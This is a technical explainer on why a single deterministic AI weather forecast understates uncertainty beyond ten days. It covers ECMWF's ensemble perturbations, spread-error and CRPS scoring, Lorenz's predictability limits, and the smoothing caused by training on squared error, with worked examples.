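# Deterministic and ensemble weather forecasts: why a single AI forecast understates uncertainty beyond ten days

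## Single forecasts, ensembles and how they are scored

A numerical weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, called the analysis, and calculates how that state will change. The lead time is the interval between the start of the forecast and the moment it describes. Lead times of roughly 3 to 15 days make up the medium range.

A deterministic forecast comes from a single run of a weather model. It gives one future state of the atmosphere with no probabilities attached, such as 14 degrees and light rain in Vienna ten days from now. An ensemble is a set of many runs for the same period, each called a member. If 15 of 50 members have rain in Vienna on that day, the forecast chance of rain is 30%.

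The analysis is never exactly right. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its analysis by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast, and both contain errors (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). Centres run ensembles because small differences today can lead to very different weather several days later (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, *TIGGE at 20*, 2026). After about two weeks, most of the information in the starting state is gone (ECMWF, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). A forecast for ten days or more ahead may still be useful, but by then the same analysis could lead to a wide range of weather.

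### How ECMWF builds its physics-based ensemble

ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a global grid. Its ensemble, IFS ENS, has 51 members, of which 50 are perturbed and one, the control, is not. According to ECMWF's user guide, *Medium Range Ensemble*, the model has a grid spacing of about 9 km and 137 vertical levels. Runs that start at 00 and 12 UTC reach 15 days, and those at 06 and 18 UTC reach 6 days. Each time step is 7.5 minutes, so a 15-day forecast takes 2,880 steps.

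ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes how Cycle 50r1, the version that went live on 12 May 2026, generates its 50 perturbed members. The perturbations have three sources.

ECMWF starts with an ensemble of data assimilations, producing the analysis 50 times with slightly altered inputs. It adds random noise to the observations, scaled to their estimated errors, and perturbs the forecast model. It also perturbs soil moisture, sea-surface temperature and sea ice, as ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* explains. The differences between the resulting analyses behave statistically like the error in any one of them.

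These 50 analyses finish too late for the ensemble to wait for them, so ECMWF uses six-hour forecasts from the previous round. Those forecasts lack the newest observations. To correct for this, ECMWF shifts the whole set towards the latest unperturbed analysis:

$$x_k = x_{\mathrm{EDA},k} + F\left(x_c - \bar{x}_{\mathrm{EDA}}\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 50$$

Here $x_k$ is the starting state of member $k$, $x_{\mathrm{EDA},k}$ is the matching six-hour forecast, $\bar{x}_{\mathrm{EDA}}$ is the mean of all 50 forecasts, and $x_c$ is the unperturbed analysis. The filter $F$ keeps only wavelengths longer than about 250 km. Before Cycle 50r1, the shift applied at every scale, and some members began with an unrealistic tropical cyclone that had two centres.

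Perturbations of this kind do not grow enough during the forecast. ECMWF therefore adds singular vectors, which are the small disturbances that would grow fastest over the next 48 hours. Formally, the leading singular vector is the disturbance $x$ that maximises

$$\frac{\lVert Mx \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

where $M$ is a linearised version of the forecast model run for 48 hours and the norm measures total energy. The second singular vector maximises the same ratio among disturbances orthogonal to the leading one, and so on. ECMWF computes 50 for each hemisphere outside the tropics and 5 for each target region around a tropical cyclone, then mixes them with random weights to give each member its own combination.

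The ensemble uses the fastest-growing disturbances, although random ones would be simpler, because it has only 50 perturbed members and the model's state has on the order of a billion dimensions. Random sampling could easily miss the few directions in which errors grow rapidly. If the members then agreed, a forecaster could not tell whether the weather was predictable that day or the ensemble had failed to explore the unstable directions.

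The size of the singular-vector perturbations depends on a scaling factor, currently 0.0175, that ECMWF sets empirically to give the ensemble adequate spread. IFS ENS therefore performs well partly because its perturbations are tuned to the physics-based model. The same perturbations may be the wrong size for a neural network.

The remaining source of differences is the model itself. It represents clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for a 9 km grid with approximate formulas whose parameters are uncertain. Early ECMWF ensembles did not account for this uncertainty, on the assumption that errors in the analysis dominate. Since 1998 ECMWF has added random perturbations for model error, and since November 2024 it has used the Stochastically Perturbed Parametrizations scheme to do so. The scheme varies 27 elements of the formulas for convection, cloud, radiation, surface exchange,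 turbulent mixing and the drag of mountains. Each element follows its own random pattern, which varies smoothly over 1,000 to 3,000 km and 3 to 30 days. Perturbations can also create too much spread, and ECMWF's *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* lists a revision of the scheme to reduce excessive spread in 10-metre wind.

The control forecast omits all three. Averaged over many forecasts, it is more accurate than any individual perturbed member, but on a given day any of the 50 may be closer to the truth.

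For years ECMWF also ran a separate high-resolution forecast, HRES, on a finer grid than computing resources allowed for the ensemble. In June 2023 the ensemble's grid spacing went from 18 km to 9 km, which made HRES meteorologically equivalent to the control, the ensemble's unperturbed run. ECMWF's *Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run* set out a two-stage merger, and with the launch of Cycle 50r1, ECMWF (2026) announced that it had removed the duplication. The unperturbed run, now called the ensemble control, still comes out earlier than the other members. ECMWF's user guide advises against treating it as a deterministic forecast, because it is one member of the ensemble and on its own gives no estimate of uncertainty or confidence.

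### How a deterministic AI model steps forward

A deterministic AI weather model replaces the physical equations with a neural network fitted to past weather. The main training data are ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of the atmosphere over many decades. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state some hours later. The training procedure compares that prediction with the reanalysis and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference, usually the squared difference, repeating this many thousands of times.

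The network predicts one short step ahead, so the operator makes a long forecast by repeatedly feeding the output back in as the next input, which is called autoregressive rollout. Google DeepMind's GraphCast advances 6 hours at a time, while Huawei's Pangu-Weather includes a network with a 24-hour step, which reaches day ten in 10 steps instead of 40. Fewer steps mean fewer chances for errors to accumulate, which is why ECMWF chose 24-hour steps for its experimental six-week AI forecasts.

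Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, both published in 2023, belong to what *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) calls the first generation of machine-learned weather models, which gave deterministic forecasts. ECMWF stopped running these and other externally developed AI models in real time when Cycle 50r1 went live.

The current case is ECMWF's own AIFS Single, the deterministic version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, operational since February 2025. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe its version 1.1. The network takes in two states of the atmosphere, the present one and the one six hours earlier, on a grid of about 0.25 degrees, and returns the state six hours ahead. Its training had two phases:

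- In pre-training it made single six-hour forecasts from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, and the training penalised their mean squared error.
- In fine-tuning it made chains of forecasts from its own output, on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2022. The chains grew one step at a time from 6 hours to 72.

The network produces a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, which takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. The longest chain in training had 12 steps, or three days, so from the fourth day on, the network's inputs are further removed from any real analysis than those it was trained on.

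Version 2 of AIFS Single replaced version 1.1 on 12 May 2026. It adds ocean waves and snow cover and was trained on newer analyses, but Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the core architecture is unchanged. AIFS Single has no random step, so the same analysis always gives the same forecast, and re-running the model does not show what else could have happened. By contrast, ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, injects random noise into the network.

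### Spread, reliability and the spread-error rule

To say that a forecast understates uncertainty, one needs a measure of how much uncertainty it ought to show. The usual measure for an ensemble is the spread, the standard deviation of the members around their mean. For $M$ members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ with mean $\bar{x}$, the variance at one place and time is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(x_m - \bar{x}\right)^2$$

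To get the spread over a region or a season, evaluators average $s^2$ over all places and dates and then take the square root. With a single forecast, $M-1$ is zero, so the spread is undefined rather than zero.

What should the spread equal? Suppose the ensemble is ideal. Then, as *FourCastNet 3* (2025) puts the assumption, the true course of the weather is indistinguishable from any one of the members. Truth $y$ and members are all draws from one distribution with some variance $\sigma^2$. The ensemble mean misses the truth for two reasons. The truth is itself a random draw, which contributes $\sigma^2$. The mean of $M$ members is also only an estimate of the distribution's centre, which contributes $\sigma^2/M$. The two errors are independent, so they add:

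$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{x}-y)^2\right] = \left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\right]$$

Under the spread-error rule, averaged over many forecasts, the squared error of the ensemble mean should equal the ensemble variance times $1 + 1/M$, where $M$ is the number of members. The correction is a negligible 2% for 50 members but a third for 3 members. For example, members of 2, 6 and 10 degrees have a mean of 6, a variance of 16 and a spread of 4. If ensembles like this one represent uncertainty correctly, the squared error of their means should average about 21.3, which corresponds to a typical error of 4.6 degrees.

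Papers usually report the rule as a ratio. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI ensemble model from Google DeepMind, multiplies the spread by $\sqrt{(M+1)/M}$ and divides by the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the ensemble mean. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) instead subtracts $s^2/M$ from the squared error before comparing the error with the spread. Either way, an ideal ensemble has a ratio of 1. A ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is under-dispersive, with members closer together than their errors justify, and a ratio above 1 means that it is over-dispersive.

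Bias distorts the ratio, since an ensemble that is always two degrees too warm has a larger error for reasons unrelated to its spread. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) breaks the error of the ensemble mean into the natural variance of the truth, the covariance of the members with each other, the covariance of the members with the truth, and the squared bias. These parts can offset one another, so a biased ensemble can still have a ratio of 1 if its members track the truth more closely than they track each other. A ratio well below 1 is therefore good evidence of a problem, provided that bias is small, while a ratio of 1 is only weak evidence that the ensemble is reliable.

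Users care about reliability, which means that events forecast with probability $p$ happen in a fraction $p$ of cases. For example, of all the days on which 30% of the members forecast rain in Vienna, it should have rained there on 30%. An under-dispersive ensemble is unreliable because it gives probabilities too close to 0 or 100%. A deterministic forecast taken at face value is the extreme case, since it gives rain a probability of either 0 or 100%.

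### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecaster can easily be reliable by giving the long-run frequency of rain every day, but that forecast is of little use. RMSE, the usual score for single forecasts, has a different drawback. It compares one value per place and time, and it penalizes a sharp forecast that is slightly misplaced. If a storm is forecast 300 km from where it strikes, RMSE counts one error where the storm was missing from the forecast and another where it was falsely present. A bland map with no storm has only the first error.

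The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares an entire forecast distribution with the one thing that happened. Lower is better. For $M$ members and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lvert x_j - y\rvert \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\lvert x_j - x_k\rvert$$

The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between members. It gives credit for spread, so an ensemble does not score better merely because its members are close together.

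If the members are again 2, 6 and 10 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 8 degrees, the members miss by 6, 2 and 2, so the first term is 10/3, or 3.33. The pairs of members differ by 4, 8 and 4. The double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 32, and dividing by $2 \times 3^2 = 18$ gives 1.78. The CRPS is 10/3 − 32/18, or 1.56. For a single forecast of 6 degrees, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error, 2. The ensemble scores better than the single forecast, although both are centred on 6 degrees.

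The ensemble scores better on average, but not every time. If the temperature had been exactly 6 degrees, the single forecast would have scored a perfect 0 and the ensemble 0.89. To see the average advantage, suppose the analysis leaves 2, 6 and 10 degrees equally likely. We can then compare the single forecast with two ensembles, one with too little spread and one that is well spread.

| Forecast | Outcome 2 | Outcome 6 | Outcome 10 | Average CRPS |
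|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast of 6 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 2.67 |
| Members 5, 6 and 7 | 3.56 | 0.22 | 3.56 | 2.44 |
| Members 2, 6 and 10 | 2.22 | 0.89 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

The ensemble with too little spread barely improves on the single forecast, even though it has as many members as the one with the right spread. Most of the gain comes from getting the spread right.

Evaluators often use a variant, the fair CRPS, which replaces $2M^2$ with $2M(M-1)$ so that small ensembles are not penalized for their size. In the example with an outcome of 8, the fair CRPS is 0.67. It is undefined for a single forecast, because the denominator is zero when $M = 1$, so comparing a single run with an ensemble requires the plain CRPS. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

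### Three ways of understating uncertainty

The complaint that a single AI forecast hides uncertainty bundles together separate faults, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most obvious limitation of a single run is that it gives no probabilities. This is as true of the IFS control, with its detailed physics, as it is of an AI forecast. A user who knows from experience how wrong ten-day forecasts usually are can estimate some of the uncertainty, but the run does not show whether today's forecast is easier or harder than usual to get right.

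A network trained on squared error also smooths its fields. A misplaced storm counts as two errors, so training favours weaker features as the positions of weather systems become harder to predict. Lang and colleagues compare one-day and ten-day forecasts of the north-south wind about 1.5 km up. The IFS member keeps its fine detail, while the AIFS trained on squared error loses it. Meteorologists measure this loss as a fall in activity, meaning how strongly a forecast field varies compared with real weather. The practical danger is that forecasts understate extremes. Moldovan and colleagues found that the pre-operational AIFS forecast heavy rain, above 10 mm, too rarely over Europe in 2023, and they suggest smoothing and the coarser grid as possible causes. ECMWF has since worked to reduce the smoothing, and AIFS Single v2 varies more than v1.1 did. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry,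 Clare and colleagues (2026) accept a slightly worse RMSE in exchange for what they regard as a more useful forecast. The amount of smoothing therefore depends partly on the training target and tuning, and it can vary between versions of one model.

The remaining fault is that the forecasts may diverge too little when the network is run many times from perturbed analyses to obtain probabilities. Lang and colleagues report that ensembles built from first-generation models tended to have too little spread, and they link this to the models' difficulty in representing the atmosphere's natural variability. Such an ensemble is more misleading than a single forecast because users may mistake its narrow range for justified confidence. The network is not necessarily the cause, since the initial perturbations may have been too small or the wrong shape for a model they were not designed for. Distinguishing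 these explanations requires giving an AI model and a physics-based model the same perturbations and comparing how fast each set of forecasts separates.

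## Theory of error growth and of training on squared error

The theory of error growth describes how quickly two nearly identical states of the atmosphere become as different as two random days from the same season. That rate is the standard for judging whether the members of an AI ensemble separate too slowly. The theory of training on squared error explains how the single map an AI model produces can score well while leaving out much of what might happen.

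### How small errors grow

Edward Lorenz laid the foundation for the theory of error growth in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), which considered systems that obey fixed laws, stay within bounds and never repeat themselves exactly. Because such a system stays within bounds, it must eventually come very close to a state it has already passed through. If small differences between states stayed small, the system would then follow nearly the same course as before, and so would repeat itself. A system that does not repeat is therefore unstable, meaning that two states too similar to tell apart can develop into very different ones. Lorenz found this behaviour in three equations that give a simplified description of convection in a layer of fluid. Weather has daily and yearly cycles, but what remains after subtracting them does not repeat, and no analysis of the atmosphere's current state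 is exact.

The argument gives no rate. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that errors doubled about every four days in very simple models and every two to four days in the larger ones of the time. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, put the doubling time of the fastest-growing errors at roughly 1.5 to 2 days. If errors always doubled in a fixed time $D$, an error of size $\delta_0$ in the analysis would reach size $\Delta$ after

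$$T = D \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\right)$$

With a doubling time of two days, each tenfold reduction in the initial error would extend the forecast range by 6.6 days. Under this theory, good enough observations would make weather predictable arbitrarily far ahead.

### Why better observations eventually stop helping

In 1969 Lorenz published a calculation suggesting that, in some fluids, a forecast fails after a finite time however small the initial error. This is a much stricter limit than the instability he described in 1963 implies. *The real butterfly effect* argues that Lorenz meant the 1969 result, not the 1963 one, when he spoke of the butterfly effect.

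Small motions in the atmosphere change faster than large ones. In Lorenz's 1969 model, an error in the pattern of individual cumulus clouds reached its maximum in about an hour. Meteorologists call such an error saturated, meaning that the forecast clouds resemble the real ones no more than clouds from another day would. The error spreads to slightly larger motions, whose errors saturate in turn and spread to still larger ones. In the model, errors saturated after a few days for the storms on an ordinary weather map and after a few weeks for the largest patterns.

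The total time stays finite because each stage is shorter than the one above it. Suppose that errors need a time $T_0$ to overwhelm eddies of some large size $L$, a time $qT_0$ for eddies of size $L/2$, $q^2T_0$ for size $L/4$, and so on. An error that begins at an arbitrarily small size then reaches size $L$ after

$$T = T_0\left(1 + q + q^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{T_0}{1-q}$$

The value of $q$ depends on how the atmosphere's kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. If the energy at wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves that fit in a given distance) falls off as $k^{-p}$, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to $k^{-(3-p)/2}$, so $q = 2^{-(3-p)/2}$. Aircraft measurements that Garg and colleagues cite give $p = 5/3$ for motions smaller than roughly 500 to 1,000 km, so $q$ is 0.63 and the sum is 2.7 times $T_0$. For larger motions they give $p = 3$, so $q$ is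 1 and the sum grows without limit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, attribute to Lorenz the result that predictability has a finite limit only if the energy spectrum is shallower than $k^{-3}$.

If $T_0$ is one day, an error that begins in eddies of size $L/8$ reaches size $L$ after 2.28 days. An error that begins at $L/1{,}024$ takes 2.69 days, and the limit for ever smaller initial sizes is 2.70 days. Observing the atmosphere in finer detail than $L/8$ therefore gains less than half a day. The exponential formula above would predict a much larger gain, but it applies only to errors that are tiny at every scale. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) points out that no conceivable weather model will resolve the smallest eddies, where viscosity damps the motion, so the growth rate of infinitesimal errors matters little for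 real forecasts.

According to Lorenz's 1975 paper, errors in the small scales reach their limit within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have caused errors of about 1 degree and 1 metre per second in the larger scales, which then double every three days as if they had been in the analysis from the start. At that rate, the temperature error would be 2 degrees on day four, 4 on day seven and 8 on day ten, but growth slows as errors approach the size of the natural variations. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day weather cannot be forecast beyond an absolute limit of a few weeks.

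Researchers dispute how much of the error in real forecasts arises this way. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms in which the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, and concluded that errors arising at large scales may often limit such forecasts. Lorenz's 1969 model also leaves out the process by which storms draw energy from temperature contrasts, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged. The dispute matters much more for how far ahead forecasts could one day reach than for a forecast made today, because today's analysis has errors at both large and small scales.

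### Estimates of the limit

The familiar two-week limit on predictability is older than the 1969 argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to Charney and colleagues, who in 1966 found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model and extrapolated from that rate.

By the early 1980s Lorenz could use real forecasts. *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* used 100 days of ECMWF forecasts and compared those made for the same day at different lead times. Two such forecasts differ only because they start from different analyses, so the rate at which they diverge shows how fast errors would grow if the model were perfect. Lorenz compared this rate with the forecasts' actual errors and judged that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

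Forecasters measure skill by the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation between the forecast and actual departures from the seasonal average. They conventionally consider a forecast useful while this correlation is above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues report that ECMWF's best single forecasts stayed above 0.6 for about 7 days in the 1980s and for around 10 days at the time of their study.

One experiment tested how much further ahead forecasts could reach by running 10-member ensembles of the 9 km IFS for 20 days, from three consecutive days in December 2015 and three in June 2016. Some ensembles began with perturbations as large as real analysis errors, and others with perturbations a tenth of that size. The model itself was not perturbed. In the ensembles with realistic errors, the variance of the midlatitude wind at 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up, stopped growing after 10 to 12 days. With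 errors a tenth as large, it stopped growing after 14 to 15 days. A tenfold improvement in the analysis, which no centre is close to achieving, thus gained three to five days. Halving the error would gain about two days.

The limit was shorter for smaller features. In the ensembles with the smaller errors, forecasts lost all skill in under 3 days for features smaller than 200 km, under 5 days for those smaller than 400 km and under 10 days for those smaller than 1,000 km. Two runs of a different American model, on a 3 km grid fine enough to represent large thunderstorms directly, diverged at a similar rate.

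Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with a simple equation for $\varepsilon$, the error variance as a fraction of its saturated value:

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\alpha\varepsilon + \beta)(1 - \varepsilon)$$

The term with $\alpha$ makes existing errors in the large-scale flow grow in proportion to their size. The constant $\beta$ represents new error from small-scale processes such as convection, which arises however good the analysis is. The last factor stops the growth at saturation. If $\beta$ were zero, every improvement in the analysis would extend the range of useful forecasts. Because $\beta$ is positive, the fitted curve barely moved when the team reduced the initial error from a small value to one part in ten billion.

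These are estimates from models, and Žagar and Szunyogh published a comment questioning the method. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that the objection about model error does not apply to a limit defined for a nearly perfect model. That defence is fair, but it means that the 15-day figure applies to the simulated atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues say that the estimate may change as models improve, and they suspect it is optimistic because finer models will probably include more small-scale instability. Other studies, reviewed by Vonich and Hakim, found somewhat longer limits. For single forecasts, the limit was about 17 days in the midlatitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. For ensembles, whose averages filter out some of the unpredictable detail, it was up to about 23 days.

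### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim reached much longer ranges by working backwards from known weather. They started a coarse, 1-degree version of GraphCast from an ERA5 state and compared its forecast with ERA5 data for the following days. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each number in the starting state affected the error. They adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and repeated the procedure, gradually lengthening the period that the forecast had to match.

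Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts from 732 times, two a day throughout 2020, to better match the weather over 14 days. This reduced the squared error at day ten by 86% on average, and by 77% in the worst case. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days. Those forecasts kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained measurably better than unadjusted ones up to day 33. The adjustments were about as large as typical analysis errors. Vonich and Hakim take this as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days at large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

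If the adjusted states were closer to the real atmosphere, rather than merely cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes, they should also improve another model's forecasts. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) ran forecasts from 36 dates in 2017, keeping the ERA5 starting state fixed and making a separate small correction to GraphCast's weights for each forecast. This reduced the training error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. Using a different weight correction for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. If changing the model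 works about as well as changing the starting state, a good fit from adjusting the starting state cannot show that the starting state caused the error.

Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under that rule, changes to the starting state alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, while the reduction in Pangu-Weather's error rose from 14% to 21%. Vonich and Hakim now say these results cast doubt on their reading of the 30-day forecasts as evidence for a longer limit of predictability, because they cannot tell where a meaningful correction ends and overfitting to one stretch of weather begins.

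Even on the most optimistic interpretation, the method needs the future weather as an input, so a forecaster who has only today's analysis cannot use it to reduce the uncertainty of a real forecast.

### Why some ten-day forecasts are more uncertain than others

Errors grow at different rates on different days. In Zhang and colleagues' winter case, differences between ensemble members appeared first in areas of rain around a developing storm near the west coast of the United States. They grew and moved with the storm and also spread upstream and downstream. Within three days they covered the whole midlatitude belt, though they were still largest in the storms. An analysis error tends to grow more slowly in a calm region than next to a deepening low.

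The fitted $\alpha$ was larger in the winter case and $\beta$ was larger in the summer case, which fits winter's stronger temperature contrasts and summer's stronger convection.

An ensemble's spread grows until it reaches a ceiling set by the system's natural variability, and the growth rate determines how soon it gets there. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, separated the growth rate from the ceiling in Lorenz's toy atmosphere, which has eight slow variables, each coupled to many fast ones. They perturbed the starting states by 5% of the natural variability and, in some ensembles, added random variation to the model. These changes affected how quickly the runs drifted apart but did not raise the long-term variance. Random variation that persisted over time was especially effective at increasing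 the early spread.

By day ten, the members of an ensemble forecast should differ nearly as much as the weather varies, at least for midlatitude winds. If a model's maps are too smooth, the maximum spread among its members is too low. For example, if its storms are half as strong as real ones, its members cannot differ as much as real weather states do, however the operator perturbs them.

### What training on squared error returns

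Smooth maps follow directly from the usual way of training an AI weather model. Let $x$ be the analysis and $Y$ the weather at some place several days later. Because the analysis leaves the true state of the atmosphere uncertain, $Y$ has a whole distribution of possible values for the same $x$. The network must give one number, $f(x)$. Write $\mu(x)$ for the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes that are possible given $x$. The expected squared error is then

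$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f(x))^2 \mid x\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \left(\mu(x) - f(x)\right)^2$$

Suppose $f(x)$ is the network's forecast from input $x$, and $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the outcome $Y$ given $x$. The error $Y - f(x)$ is the sum of $Y - \mu(x)$ and $\mu(x) - f(x)$. Squaring this sum and averaging over $Y$ gives $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + (\mu(x) - f(x))^2$, because $Y - \mu(x)$ averages to zero and the cross term vanishes. The network cannot change the variance, so the expected squared error is smallest when $f(x) = \mu(x)$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training on squared error therefore pushes the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes, which may not itself be a possible outcome.

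The best single-valued forecast depends on the score used to judge it. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, simulated 10,000 pairs of weather states and outcomes and derived several single-valued forecasts from the same information, so none contained more knowledge of the weather than the others. The conditional mean had the lowest RMSE, at 7.58, compared with 7.75 for the median and 12.46 for the value that the outcome exceeds 10% of the time. The median had the lowest mean absolute error, and the forecast with the worst RMSE did best on a score designed for the upper tail. The mean is the best forecast under RMSE, but someone worried about a flood would want the upper tail.

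The natural variance $\sigma^2$ of the weather splits into two shares:

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{r^2\sigma^2}_{\text{predictable}} + \underbrace{(1 - r^2)\,\sigma^2}_{\text{unpredictable}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the conditional mean and the outcome. The predictable share is the variance of the conditional mean from one forecast to the next, and the unpredictable share is the average variance of the outcomes around it. At very short lead times $r$ is close to 1. When the analysis no longer holds any information about the outcome, $r$ is 0 and the conditional mean is the seasonal average.

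### An illustrative example at day ten

The height of the 500 hPa surface, the altitude at which the air pressure falls to 500 hPa, is low over storms and high over settled weather. Suppose, for illustration, that at some place it varies around its seasonal average with a standard deviation of 100 m, and that $r$ is 0.5 at day ten. Then 25% of the variance is predictable and 75% is unpredictable.

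The conditional mean then has a standard deviation of $0.5 \times 100 = 50$ m, half that of the real weather. Its RMSE is $100\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 87 m, and a reliable ensemble should have the same spread.

A realistic single run, such as one member of a perfect ensemble, varies by the full 100 m. The run and the real weather are independent random draws from the same set of possible outcomes. Each differs from the conditional mean by 87 m on average, so they typically differ from each other by $\sqrt{2} \times 87$, or 122 m. A single run of a perfect model therefore has an RMSE 41% higher than the mean of a large ensemble made with the same model. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) credits this factor of √2 to Leith, who derived it in 1974. It also follows from the spread-error rule for an ensemble of one member.

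If the conditional mean on a particular day is +50 m and the possible outcomes follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 87 m, the chance of exceeding +200 m is about 4%, nearly double the roughly 2% in the seasonal record. If the conditional mean were −50 m, the chance would be 0.2%. A single map showing +50 m does not give these probabilities. Over many years, conditional-mean maps would exceed +200 m only about 3 times in 100,000, although the real height does so more than 2 times in 100.

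Whether $r = 0.5$ is reasonable depends on the measure. A realistic run has a correlation of $r^2$ with the outcome, so the anomaly correlation of about 0.6 that ECMWF's best single forecasts reach at day ten implies an $r$ of nearly 0.8. With that $r$, the conditional mean would vary by 77 m and have an RMSE of 63 m. Zhang and colleagues' wind variance is almost saturated by day ten, which implies an $r$ close to 0. The example's $r$ lies between these two values, and the factor of √2 is the same for all three.

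### Lower RMSE from flattening alone

The conditional mean earns part of its advantage by averaging over many possible futures, which brings out what they have in common. A forecast can also gain without any new information, by becoming flatter. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show this with a forecast whose standard deviation is $s$, in units of the natural variability, and whose correlation with the outcome is $\rho$. Its expected squared error, in the same units, is

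$$s^2 + 1 - 2s\rho$$

which is lowest when $s = \rho$. The less a forecast correlates with the outcome, the less it should vary if the only aim is a low squared error. In the example, the realistic run has a correlation of 0.25 with the outcome. Multiplying all its departures from the seasonal average by 0.25 leaves every high and low exactly where it was and cuts the RMSE by a fifth.

| Day-ten forecast in the example | Variability | Correlation with outcome | RMSE |
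|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic single run | 100 m | 0.25 | 122 m |
| Seasonal average | 0 m | none | 100 m |
| Realistic run with departures cut to a quarter | 25 m | 0.25 | 97 m |
| Conditional mean | 50 m | 0.50 | 87 m |

The realistic run scores worse than the seasonal average, although it is the only one of the four that looks like weather. Flattening accounts for 25 m of the 35 m difference between its score and the conditional mean's.

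A lower RMSE at long lead times is therefore weak evidence of a better model. Brenowitz and colleagues say that any model with apparently better deterministic skill at long lead times achieves it by artificially reducing the variance of its forecasts. That is true of a model that beats the √2 limit, but before errors reach that limit, a model can also improve by placing weather systems more accurately. Gneiting and colleagues describe a related concern that RMSE may favour AI models because, unlike physics-based models, they are trained on it. According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers compared it with optimally blurred forecasts and found that smoothing did not fully explain its advantage.

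### The double penalty for misplaced storms

Squared error counts a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it causes the flattening.

Suppose a low 40 hPa deep will form in one of five widely separated places, all equally likely. A forecast that picks one place has no error a fifth of the time and otherwise has two errors of 40 hPa, so its expected sum of squared errors is $0.8 \times 2 \times 40^2 = 2{,}560$. Forecasting no storm at all gives one error of 40 hPa, or 1,600. The conditional mean is a map with five shallow dips of 8 hPa, and it scores $32^2 + 4 \times 8^2 = 1{,}280$. This is half the squared error of the forecast that picks one place, which is Leith's factor again, but the map shows a state of the atmosphere that will not occur, and a shipping company using it would see no dangerous low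 anywhere.

How badly must a storm be misplaced before it would be better to leave it out? Garg and colleagues give a formula for a wave of amplitude $A$. If the forecast has the wave at full strength but shifted by a distance $d$, and the wavelength is $\lambda$, the mean squared error is

$$A^2\left[1 - \cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

A forecast that leaves out a wave of amplitude $A$ has a mean squared error of $A^2/2$. A sharp forecast, which includes the wave at full amplitude but shifts its position, has the same error when the shift is a sixth of the wavelength. For a wave 1,200 km long this is 200 km, a modest error in a forecast for several days ahead. When the shift is half a wavelength, so that the forecast has highs in place of lows, the sharp forecast has four times the squared error of the flat one.

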